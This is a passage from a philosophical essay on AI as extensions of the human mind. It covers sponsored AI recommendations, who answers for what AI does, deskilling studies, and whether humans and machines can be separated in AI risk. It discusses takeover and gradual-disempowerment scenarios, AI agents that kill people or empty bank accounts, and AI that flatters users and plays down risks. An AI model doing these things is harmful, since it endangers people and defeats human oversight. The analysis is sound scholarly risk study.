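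Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine what such a lease might involve. A diner who has ordered fish wants a fresh white wine but can't decide which. Her glasses contain a camera and a small speaker, and their AI system has data on her tastes and an image of the wine list. Just as she hesitates, the system suggests a brand whose maker has paid for the recommendation. She might have picked that wine anyway, so she cannot easily tell whether she has made her own choice. Similarly, a writing assistant might suggest references to scholars whose universities had bought a marketing package.

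Personalization makes outside influence on an AI system harder to detect. A system that has learned from everything a person has written may seem entirely her own, even if its developer has also trained it on material from an investor. The user of a notebook decides what goes into it, but a language model's developer does most of the tuning, and the user may be unable to find out what else the developer has tuned it to do.

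A lease does not prevent something from being an extension, since a hired artificial leg still works as a leg. But it gives someone else a continuing hold over what the user relies on. Hernández-Orallo and Vold draw strong conclusions from this. They argue that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or take part of it away because she can no longer pay. They also want developers to build extenders that people can remove without being left helpless, and want certification to cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working. (It may have weakened the skills she would then need.)

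Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* asks whether people should have a say in how their extended minds are designed, given the advertisements they see every day. They should, whether or not their devices are really part of their minds. Otto has a complaint when someone tears a page out of his notebook, and so does the diner, even if her glasses are only an aid. Her complaint is more serious if the glasses are part of her mind, because the wine company has then bought influence inside it.

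### Who answers for the result

If an AI system were simply part of its user, the user would seem to be responsible for whatever it did. That would suit its makers, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that software licences already tend to put responsibility on the user. They also warn that companies could use "extended" humans to get round rules against autonomous systems. For example, if a law forbade machines to decide alone who gets a loan, a bank could employ someone to press "approve" after each of the machine's decisions and say that a human had decided with the help of a tool. Under the third question, the bank's claim fails if the employee has no time to examine the cases.

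Telakivi and colleagues think responsibility has to be judged case by case. On their account, a person is morally responsible only if she can choose freely, consider what she ought to do, and act on her conclusion. An AI extender can help with any of these. They imagine a man, Riku, who wants to respond to other people's feelings but cannot recognize them. A helmet that reads faces and tones of voice lets him notice when he has upset someone, so people can reasonably hold him responsible in situations where they could not before.

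Telakivi and colleagues also describe a character named Reko, who uses an AI assistant to plan his busy days. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and tells him what to give up, until his choices come from the device rather than him. They conclude that the assistant has undermined his status as a moral agent. Depending on the case, the designer or the user may be to blame for what goes wrong, and it matters whether the user chose the device knowing the risks.

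They are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the responsible person, but Reko's assistant as something outside him that gets in his way. They defend this difference by arguing that an agent includes whatever gives him the abilities that responsibility requires. Awkwardly, this means the same device could be part of a person while it works well and an outside obstacle once it does not. The questions about control avoid this problem, because Riku still decides how to respond to the helmet's information, while Reko's assistant has begun to choose for him.

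People can also be responsible for harm done by something that is not part of them. Employers, for example, often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work. Similarly, a programmer who leaves an agent alone for a day with access to her company's systems may be at fault for what it does, even though it is not an extension of her, because she chose to leave it alone and could have restricted its access.

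The accountant and the coding agent differ most here. If the accountant cheats the tax office, she can lose her licence or go to prison. A coding agent has no money to pay damages and no career to lose, so someone else has to answer for it. A law could make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the user did not ask for. To apply it, a court would have to answer the first two questions about control, because it would need to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action or the model had chosen it in pursuit of something else.

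## What relying on tools does to people's own abilities

Hernández-Orallo and Vold want people to be able to give up an AI extender without being left helpless, because a tool may replace an ability instead of adding to it. Someone who does every sum on a calculator can handle harder sums than before, but may get worse at mental arithmetic. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Deskilling is the loss of a skill.

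To tell whether a tool adds to a person's ability or replaces it, we need to measure how well she does a task both with the tool and without it. Suppose a taxi driver can find 70 out of 100 addresses from memory and 95 with a navigation app. After two years of following the app, she finds 98 with it but only 50 from memory. The app now seems almost twice as useful, since it adds 48 addresses instead of 25, but 20 of that 23-address increase comes from her finding fewer addresses from memory.

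The two measures can also rise together. Another driver might study the app's routes in the evening, practice driving with it switched off, and eventually find 98 addresses with the app and 85 without it.

### Plato and McLuhan

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks and stop practising their memories. He adds that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. The king was probably right that people who can write things down memorize fewer long speeches. But literate people also remember much of what they read, including things they could never have heard from anyone nearby.

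McLuhan called the extension of the body a self-amputation and thought it always involved some loss. He suggested that when new burdens strain a part of the body, people hand its work to a technology, and the nervous system protects itself by numbing that part. He was partly describing people's failure to notice what a medium does to them, which is hard to test. If he also meant that extending an ability always weakens it, then one example of an ability that grew stronger when extended would prove him wrong.

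### Doctors who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a small camera to check a patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had worked with such a system performed when it was off.

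The records came from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

The figure was 25.3 percent with the AI on. A hospital that compared only days with AI and days without it would conclude that AI helped its doctors, although they had done no worse before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had also got used to having it.

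The AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so they could not check whether results would have fallen over the same months without it.

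Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
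|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first stage to the last, so the doctors seemed not to have gained or lost skill from using the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last stage. For this group, that stage also came well over a year after the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from the AI.

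Evidence of deskilling among doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that training with AI improved doctors' later examinations, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

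### Students who practised with AI

Unlike experienced doctors, students have not yet learned the skill they are practising. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students access to the language model GPT-4 during mathematics practice. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 at a large school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

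One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve problems on request. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions meant to protect learning. It asked students what they knew and helped them fill the gaps instead of giving them answers. A third group practised without AI.

During practice, the students with GPT Base got grades 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor got grades 127 percent higher. On a later test that everyone took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had never had it, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

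Because the researchers assigned the groups at random and then took the AI away, this is strong evidence that people can perform better with a tool but worse without it afterward. It also shows that practice grades can be misleading, since GPT Tutor more than doubled them but its users did no better than other students on the test. The students with GPT Base used the AI as a "crutch" and missed the practice they needed to learn a skill, rather than losing one they already had.

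A later trial at the University of Maryland is much harder to interpret. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. They randomly chose half the instructors to offer an AI tutor that could draw on course materials. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. These students also participated much less in online course activities such as discussions and quizzes. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain.

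Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the tutor. If it had harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. That is hard to believe, especially as about 40 percent of users tried it in only one session. The tutor's arrival may have changed how instructors ran their classes, or, with only 30 instructors, the two groups may have differed by chance. The result also doesn't cleanly measure how students perform without such tools, because course grades can include homework, and students in both groups could have used other chatbots.

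Other trials found benefits. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. Students whose classes had used the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams where AI could not help them, mostly taken with pen and paper under supervision. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test.

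### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that people can get better at something after machines surpass them comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. Professionals can study with such programs but have to play without them, so their games show how well they perform unaided.

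*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the best move available. A move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if the best move gave a 55 percent chance and the player's move gave 52 percent, the score was 97.

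The quality of play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from all previously recorded games scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points, even though the other moves also improved by about 0.6 points.

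The players might simply have memorized the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. Almost every game has left all recorded games behind by move 21, so players could hardly have memorized the right replies, yet these moves also improved.
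- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line. These replies had also improved, although no memorized sequence would have covered them.

Memorization therefore cannot explain the whole improvement. The researchers did not know which players had studied with AI and looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, so they cannot prove that AI caused the improvement. But the timing makes any other explanation unlikely. Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

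If McLuhan meant that extending an ability always weakens it, Go is a good counterexample. A professional may use AI to analyse a game after playing it, but she has to find every move herself in the next one. She cannot delegate the work that maintains her skill, and she has a strong reason to learn from the program.

### What offloading research supports

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short overview of the research, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn a skill for a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic abilities, such as paying attention or holding a few things in mind, contribute to many skills.

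People learn skills by practising them, so Cash and colleagues think that handing all the practice over to AI will almost certainly hinder learning. They also expect existing skills to decay as a result, since practice protects against forgetting. People also remember less of what they study if they can store it elsewhere, partly because they put less effort into learning it. In one experiment, participants learned about a topic from either an AI system or a Google search, then wrote advice to a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful.

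We have less reason to expect relying on tools to damage basic abilities. Years of research on brain training have found that people improve at the tasks they practise but at little else. If extra practice barely improves attention, less practice may not harm it much. But schooling seems to change basic abilities a little, so relying on tools throughout childhood might too.

Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, are more worried. They argue that calculators took over procedures and search engines the task of looking things up, but language models can also weigh evidence and construct an argument. A teenager who always leaves this to a model may never learn to judge whether its answers are good. They accept that there is little direct long-term evidence because the technology is new. Their argument is still a reason not to assume that language models will prove as harmless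 as calculators.

### Lost skill, missing skill and low effort

People may do badly without a tool because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or aren't trying very hard. Depending on the cause, they may need to be taught the skill or given a reason to try.

The Turkish students were learning new material, so they most likely scored low because they never learned it. The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before, so if the AI caused their drop in performance, they had either lost skill or made less effort. Cash and colleagues treat the drop as possible skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Low effort seems more likely, because the doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and were unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. It would also fit the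 Norwegian result, if doctors concentrate again once they know they won't have help.

To tell these causes apart, a study would need to test people before they got the tool and include a comparison group that never got it. It would then take the tool away permanently and test everyone several times, giving them a reason to do well. Low effort should disappear once people have enough reason to try. A lost skill should return with practice, probably faster than people first learned it, while a skill they never learned would take them as long to learn as it takes a beginner. None of the studies above does all of this.

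The usual experiment, in which people practise with AI and then take a test without it, has another weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, object that it captures only a snapshot of the result, not the process of learning. They planned to measure students' pupils and brain blood flow during a writing task to see how hard those using ChatGPT were working.

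Comparing people who choose to use a tool with people who don't gives even weaker evidence. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on about 6,000 American middle-school students with access to a mathematics site with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week there later scored higher than similar students who used it less, but they may simply have been keener on mathematics.

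### Missing a tool and missing a limb

A critic of the extension view might argue that if the taxi driver cannot find her way without the app, finding the way was never really her own ability. But someone who loses a leg can no longer walk as she did, and nobody concludes that the leg was not part of her. Dependence on a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool is separate from its user. (It doesn't show that the tool is part of her either, since the landlord depended on his rice planters.)

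A tool can be part of a person's body even if relying on it has weakened her other abilities. Most right-handed people write badly with their left hand because they have always used the right one, and the right hand is still part of the body. Someone who holds that tools can be part of the mind could make the same argument about Otto. If his notebook is part of his memory, testing him without it is like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off, and a poor result would be no surprise.

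The evidence does matter for the means claim. So far the test for that claim has been whether a person does better with a tool than without it, but a tool could pass this test by weakening its user. If a healthy man walked on crutches until his leg muscles wasted away, he would get around better with crutches than without them, although they had given him nothing he lacked before. The Polish figures may show a mild version of this, since the doctors did better with AI than without it, but no better than they had before it arrived.

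A fairer comparison is between how well a person does with a tool and how well she would have done if she had never had it. By this measure, most familiar tools clearly help. No amount of practice with the naked eye would let someone see the moons of Jupiter as well as an astronomer with a telescope can. An AI system may not help if it does something its user could have learned to do well herself.

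How well people perform without a tool also indicates what will happen, to whole societies as well as individuals, when the tool fails or its maker withdraws it. This ability matters even while the tool is working, because AI systems make mistakes and, as Bastani and colleagues note, users have to check what they produce. A student who let GPT Base solve all her practice problems is poorly prepared to notice when one of its solutions is wrong, and counting the AI as part of her mind would not change that.

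## Whether the extension view removes the line between humans and machines in AI risk

A court that has to decide whether a user or an AI system chose a harmful action treats the two as different. According to the inseparability claim, that distinction is meaningless when we judge the risks of AI. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Every machine is an extension of humans.
2. An extension is part of whatever it extends.
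3. A threat needs two distinct parties, one to pose it and one to face it.
4. Therefore, AI cannot threaten humans as something separate from them.

The best case for this argument starts with how people make and use AI. A language model learns from human writing, runs on computers people built, and belongs to a company people own. Its words harm nobody until someone acts on them or connects the model to something that can act. Any harm AI does therefore follows from many human decisions, and fearing that AI will turn against humanity may seem like fearing that your own hand will turn against you.

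Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, but several people come close. According to a blog post by Smith, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to be an extension of ourselves rather than a competitor. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior technologist at Google, disputes the idea that what computers do is inferior to or separate from human intelligence. The host who introduced his talk *What is Intelligence?* summarized his view as "AI symbiosis". She said that species do not usually live in a hierarchy of dominance, and that it is often unclear where one thing ends and another begins. That may be true, but many biologists also count parasites such as tapeworms as symbionts, so a symbiotic relationship can still harm one of the partners.

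In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl asked his audience to imagine superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself, as all living things and their environment do according to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis. "When we separate digital systems from people, we make them dangerous," he said, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. This may be good advice about how to build AI. But it assumes that engineers can separate AI from people and that the result would be dangerous, so Weyl cannot also accept the argument's conclusion.

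### Two meanings of "extension"

The first two premises seem plausible together only because "extension" can mean two things. In Brey's broad sense, an extension is anything that adds to what a person can get done. Nearly every machine is an extension in this sense, including a coding agent that works alone all day. (Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might one day effectively own themselves, and these could be exceptions because they need not serve anybody.) But the second premise is false in this sense, because the landlord's rice planters also extend him and are not part of him.

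In a stricter sense, a machine extends its user only if she controls what it does and how. Such an extension is more plausibly part of her, but the first premise is then false, because the coding agent chooses how to do its work. The argument needs a single sense of "extends" that makes both premises true, and neither sense does.

### Parts that harm the whole

Even if AI were part of humanity, it could still harm us, just as parts of the body can harm the person they belong to. A tumour grows from the body's own cells. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Some people with brain damage have a hand that acts against their wishes, for example by undoing buttons that the other hand has just done up.

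An unclear boundary between people and AI would make some decisions harder, but not meaningless. A surgeon can remove a tumour even though it is part of the patient, and she usually takes some healthy tissue as well because the tumour's edge is often unclear. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account, the police need to know whether its user told it to. They should arrest the user if she did. Otherwise, someone should shut the agent down and find out why it emptied the account.

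The argument also treats "humans" as a single party. A rifle may extend the soldier who fires it, but not the person he shoots. Likewise, an AI system that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network may be an extension of the criminal, but it can still harm the patients. The third premise is true of the criminal and the patients, who remain two distinct parties under the extension view.

AI could be dangerous even if it is part of us, just as a tumour is part of the patient's body and can still kill the patient. A defender could reply that the conclusion is only that AI cannot threaten us *as something separate*. But if the conclusion is only about how to classify the danger, it gives nobody a reason to worry less.

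### If humans are machines too

Another way to try to remove the line is to argue that humans are themselves machines. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, by the philosopher Vallor, recounts how she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference why he called AI "superhuman" when it lacked consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. He interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations.

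Vallor thinks that this way of talking makes people value themselves less. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and she objects that, under this definition, playing with your child doesn't count as intelligent. She points out that nobody calls an aeroplane or a cheetah superhuman, though both are faster than any runner. She thinks the word should describe something like Superman, who has every human quality to a greater degree.

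Vallor may be right about the word, but the danger does not depend on it. A system could take over a power grid without being able to love or grieve, and Vallor accepts that putting powerful and unpredictable AI into critical infrastructure is dangerous. Bengio thinks that brains are machines and that people risk losing control to AI. These views are consistent because one machine can wreck another, so calling the brain a machine does not settle whether AI is a threat.

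### Teams and owners

The inseparability argument fails, but it draws on a sound observation that some risks arise from people and machines working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous agents. Suppose a newspaper's reporters let an assistant choose their angles and soften their conclusions. If they publish three times as much as their rivals, they may drive those rivals out of business and leave readers with news that reflects nobody's considered judgement. The problem might not show up in tests of the assistant alone or in interviews with the reporters.

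Describing AI risk as "AI against humanity" can also draw attention away from the danger posed by the people who own and direct the machines. If one firm uses AI to replace half the workers in a town, its shareholders may gain at the workers' expense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that economic power concentrated among the owners of AI could become political power, which they could use to make other people's interests count for less.

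But neither point supports the inseparability claim. To find out what went wrong at the newspaper, an investigator would have to compare articles the reporters wrote using the assistant with articles they wrote without it. Holding owners responsible requires identifying them and what they own.

### Losing control without a hostile machine

The risk that best fits the picture of humans and machines as one entangled system is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence described by Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people keep institutions on their side explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because institutions cannot run without people.

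Their example of the second way is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide it to earn a living, and the customer can pay because somebody needs her work too. The system serves her although hardly anyone has thought about her. In early 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60 percent of America's GDP went to pay for labour, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work instead, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

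No company would have to intend this. A firm that had people check every decision would be slower than its competitors and might fail. Young people who expected AI to do a job would not train for it, which would leave employers with even less choice.

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going without any human followers. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies have since adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

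States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face that risk. Citizens could ask the state to replace their lost wages, but they would then depend on it for income when it no longer depended on their taxes.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrank towards nothing. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems used those resources more profitably. Either outcome could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

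The inseparability claim would make this risk impossible to describe. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. If machines counted as part of humanity, the human share of any such measure would always be 100 percent, even if nobody had a job or enough to eat.

### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson raises the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappear, humans will by default own the machines, and they can have AI invest their money for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people rather than pass from humans to AI. He makes the same argument about politics. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and if their AI systems are honest, those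 systems will warn them when they are about to lose control. He guesses that every human losing power, even though developers have learned to make AI do what they intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

*Also very rough response*, a reply to these objections by one of the original paper's authors, argues that formal power need not remain real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another contributor adds that property is a weaker protection for people who cannot work. A pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she cannot earn more. A co-author on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues also expects societies to give AI systems strong legal rights sooner than sceptics assume. Davidson's argument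 is much weaker if machines can own property.

The example of the king shows that a ruler can keep his title after losing his power, but it does not show that the loss would be quiet. As a commenter in the same discussion points out, English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for everyone outside the few dozen. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence through market competition, without anyone setting out to seize it. He also found the full scenario more convincing once he imagined hundreds of companies selling AI that flatters its users and plays down the risks because users prefer it.

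He thinks there will be time to respond, since a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops. Petr Jedlička goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that in gradual scenarios every reaction makes things worse, when in fact people who see a threat usually organize against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks fear of AI could transform societies before AI does.

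This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as inevitable. But people resist only if they notice what they are losing and mind losing it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may do neither when the loss is cultural, because culture shapes what people want. Someone who loses her job knows it, but someone whose tastes have shifted may feel only that she now likes different things. However, this reply fits almost any evidence, since both protest and contentment can be read as signs of danger. It would need some independent sign of harm, such as people doing worse by standards they held before the change.

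*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the account assumes present institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues say only that institutions serve people to some degree. Still, people who have never had much influence over their government may reasonably question how much they could lose.

### Whom "us" includes

Gradual disempowerment would be less alarming to someone who saw machines as our heirs. Butler described machines as our successors in his first essay on them, and some people now welcome the idea. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

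Philosophers who study existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or destroy most of its potential for good, seldom explain whom they mean by "humanity". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether some AI systems could be among "us". If some could, that would also remove the line between humans and machines, but in a way that fits badly with the extension view. An extension is part of a person, like an arm, whereas an AI system that was one of us would be a separate person, with its own interests and the ability to threaten others.

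Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which is distinct from the organism even if it depends on it. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and personality went with it, many people would say that you had a new body, which supports the psychological approach. The theories also disagree about whether a patient still exists when machines keep the organism alive but it will never think or feel again.

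On the simplest form of animalism, no AI system made of silicon could be one of us. Neither could our distant descendants if they evolved into a new species, even if they spoke our languages and read our books. Few people would call that change extinction, so Sauchelli considers a broader version, which he calls H-animalism. It counts as one of us any member of *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organism properly related to us, for example by descent and by continuing our culture.

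This version also has a problem. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by replacing everything except their nervous systems with artificial parts. The operations succeed, and everyone wakes up with their memories and goes back to work. An H-animalist has to say that humanity has died out, because the organisms have not survived. Sauchelli suspects that most people who worry about existential risk would disagree and should therefore prefer the psychological approach.

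Under the psychological approach, whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what minds require. If being one of us requires consciousness, and consciousness requires living tissue, digital systems are excluded. If functionalism is true, an AI system with the right kind of mind could be one of us. Sauchelli doubts this because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that matters. He also notes that if our survival depends on our memories, an event that erased everyone's memory would be an existential catastrophe, even if it left every body unharmed.

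But counting AI systems among us would not mean that anyone alive today survives in them. On the psychological approach to personal identity, a person continues to exist only if her own memories, plans and character continue. A machine with the same general kind of mind does not have hers, just as a stranger does not. If AI killed everyone alive and replaced them with such machines, "we" might continue as a group even though no present member survived.

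### Wide and narrow definitions of humanity

Other philosophers start from what is valuable about humanity, and they often define "humanity" broadly. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) in which Toby Ord says that if we create "new kinds of moral agents", the word should include them. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

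In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) thinks that humans are special because they are unusually intelligent and sentient (able to have good and bad experiences). If AI with both properties replaced us, she writes, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". She allows that the same could be true of a takeover by AI that feels nothing, provided it goes on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. She also counts some disasters without extinction as catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which could be about as bad as extinction if it condemned most future people to miserable lives.

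Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, defines humanity much more narrowly, as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She adds the last three because bodies alone do not seem to be enough. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason and, separately, a world where everyone's life is wretched. Our species would survive in both cases, but she thinks humanity would not.

The first half rules out replacement, so humanity would still have ended even if computers took over everything humans do and did it well. Finneron-Burns considers what follows if we care only about achievements and happiness. The philosopher Derek Shiller concluded in 2017 that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion using Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter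 *to us* even if it doesn't matter to the universe. We feel kinship with other humans, so it matters to us that humans write the music and make the discoveries.

Sauchelli is not persuaded and asks why kinship should be a good enough reason to guide policy. But parents do not need to prove that their child is better than other children before saving her from a fire. Kinship seems a good reason to protect someone, though it would hardly justify mistreating a machine that could suffer.

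### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, AI agents seize control of weapons and power stations and kill everyone. In the second, one company comes to own nearly all the machines and rules the world permanently. Its AI systems do exactly what its directors tell them, and most people live in misery. In the third, people freely choose to hand more and more of their work to AI and to have fewer and fewer children over three centuries, until the last human dies peacefully in old age.

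The table shows whether humanity survives, first under Finneron-Burns's definition and then under the wider definitions of Ord and Greaves. "Worthy successors" means AI systems that have whatever the wider definitions require, such as sentience or moral agency.

| Scenario | Narrow definition | Wide definitions | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI agents | Humanity ends | Humanity survives if the agents are worthy successors | Yes, if they are |
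| Rule by one company | Humanity survives, though most people do not flourish | Humanity survives, though Greaves would still call it an existential catastrophe | No |
| Slow voluntary replacement | Humanity ends | Humanity survives if the machines are worthy successors | Yes, if they are |

Rule by one company gets the same answer either way because both the rulers and their victims are human. The extension view does not help the victims. Suppose the machines really were parts of the directors' bodies, as Butler joked that a steamship could be part of a rich man's. The directors would then be enormous, and everyone else would be just as badly off. (Greaves's verdict could change if the machines were themselves sentient and happy, since she counts the welfare of all such beings. But that would be a reason to value the machines, not to excuse the directors.)

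The first and third scenarios get the same answers, although only one is a massacre, so a definition of humanity leaves out something important. On any definition, the agents in the first scenario kill billions of people who want to live, and that is a terrible wrong even if the killers go on to write symphonies. *Should The Future Be Human?* makes this point with a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens may be conscious, cultured and more advanced than we are, but we would still be right to fight back, because people have a right to their lives. The essay is much more accepting of AI successors that do not replace us by force.

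Slow replacement is harder to judge, because nobody dies before their time. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in *Extinction* (2023), Finneron-Burns took a contractualist view of extinction, which roughly means asking what individual people could reasonably object to. She concluded that extinction could be wrong because it caused people pain, early death or psychological trauma, but not because it prevented future people from being born or ended civilization. A peaceful end that everyone accepted might then wrong nobody, even though humanity would be over by her own definition. Someone who thinks future happiness matters whoever has it would disagree if the machines that replaced humans felt nothing, because all the good lives that could have followed would be lost.

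Much also depends on whether the replacement is voluntary. A couple who don't have children because they are happy without them have chosen freely. The choice is less clearly free if they can't afford children because AI has taken their jobs, or if they have spent years talking to companion programs whose makers profit from their loneliness. Each couple might say that nobody forced them, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario consists largely of such decisions. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask what the couple wanted before the machines began to influence them, and who gained from the change.

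## Whether merging with machines would protect people from AI

Some people who fear that AI will leave humans behind want humans to merge with it. The best known is Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley use "the Merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

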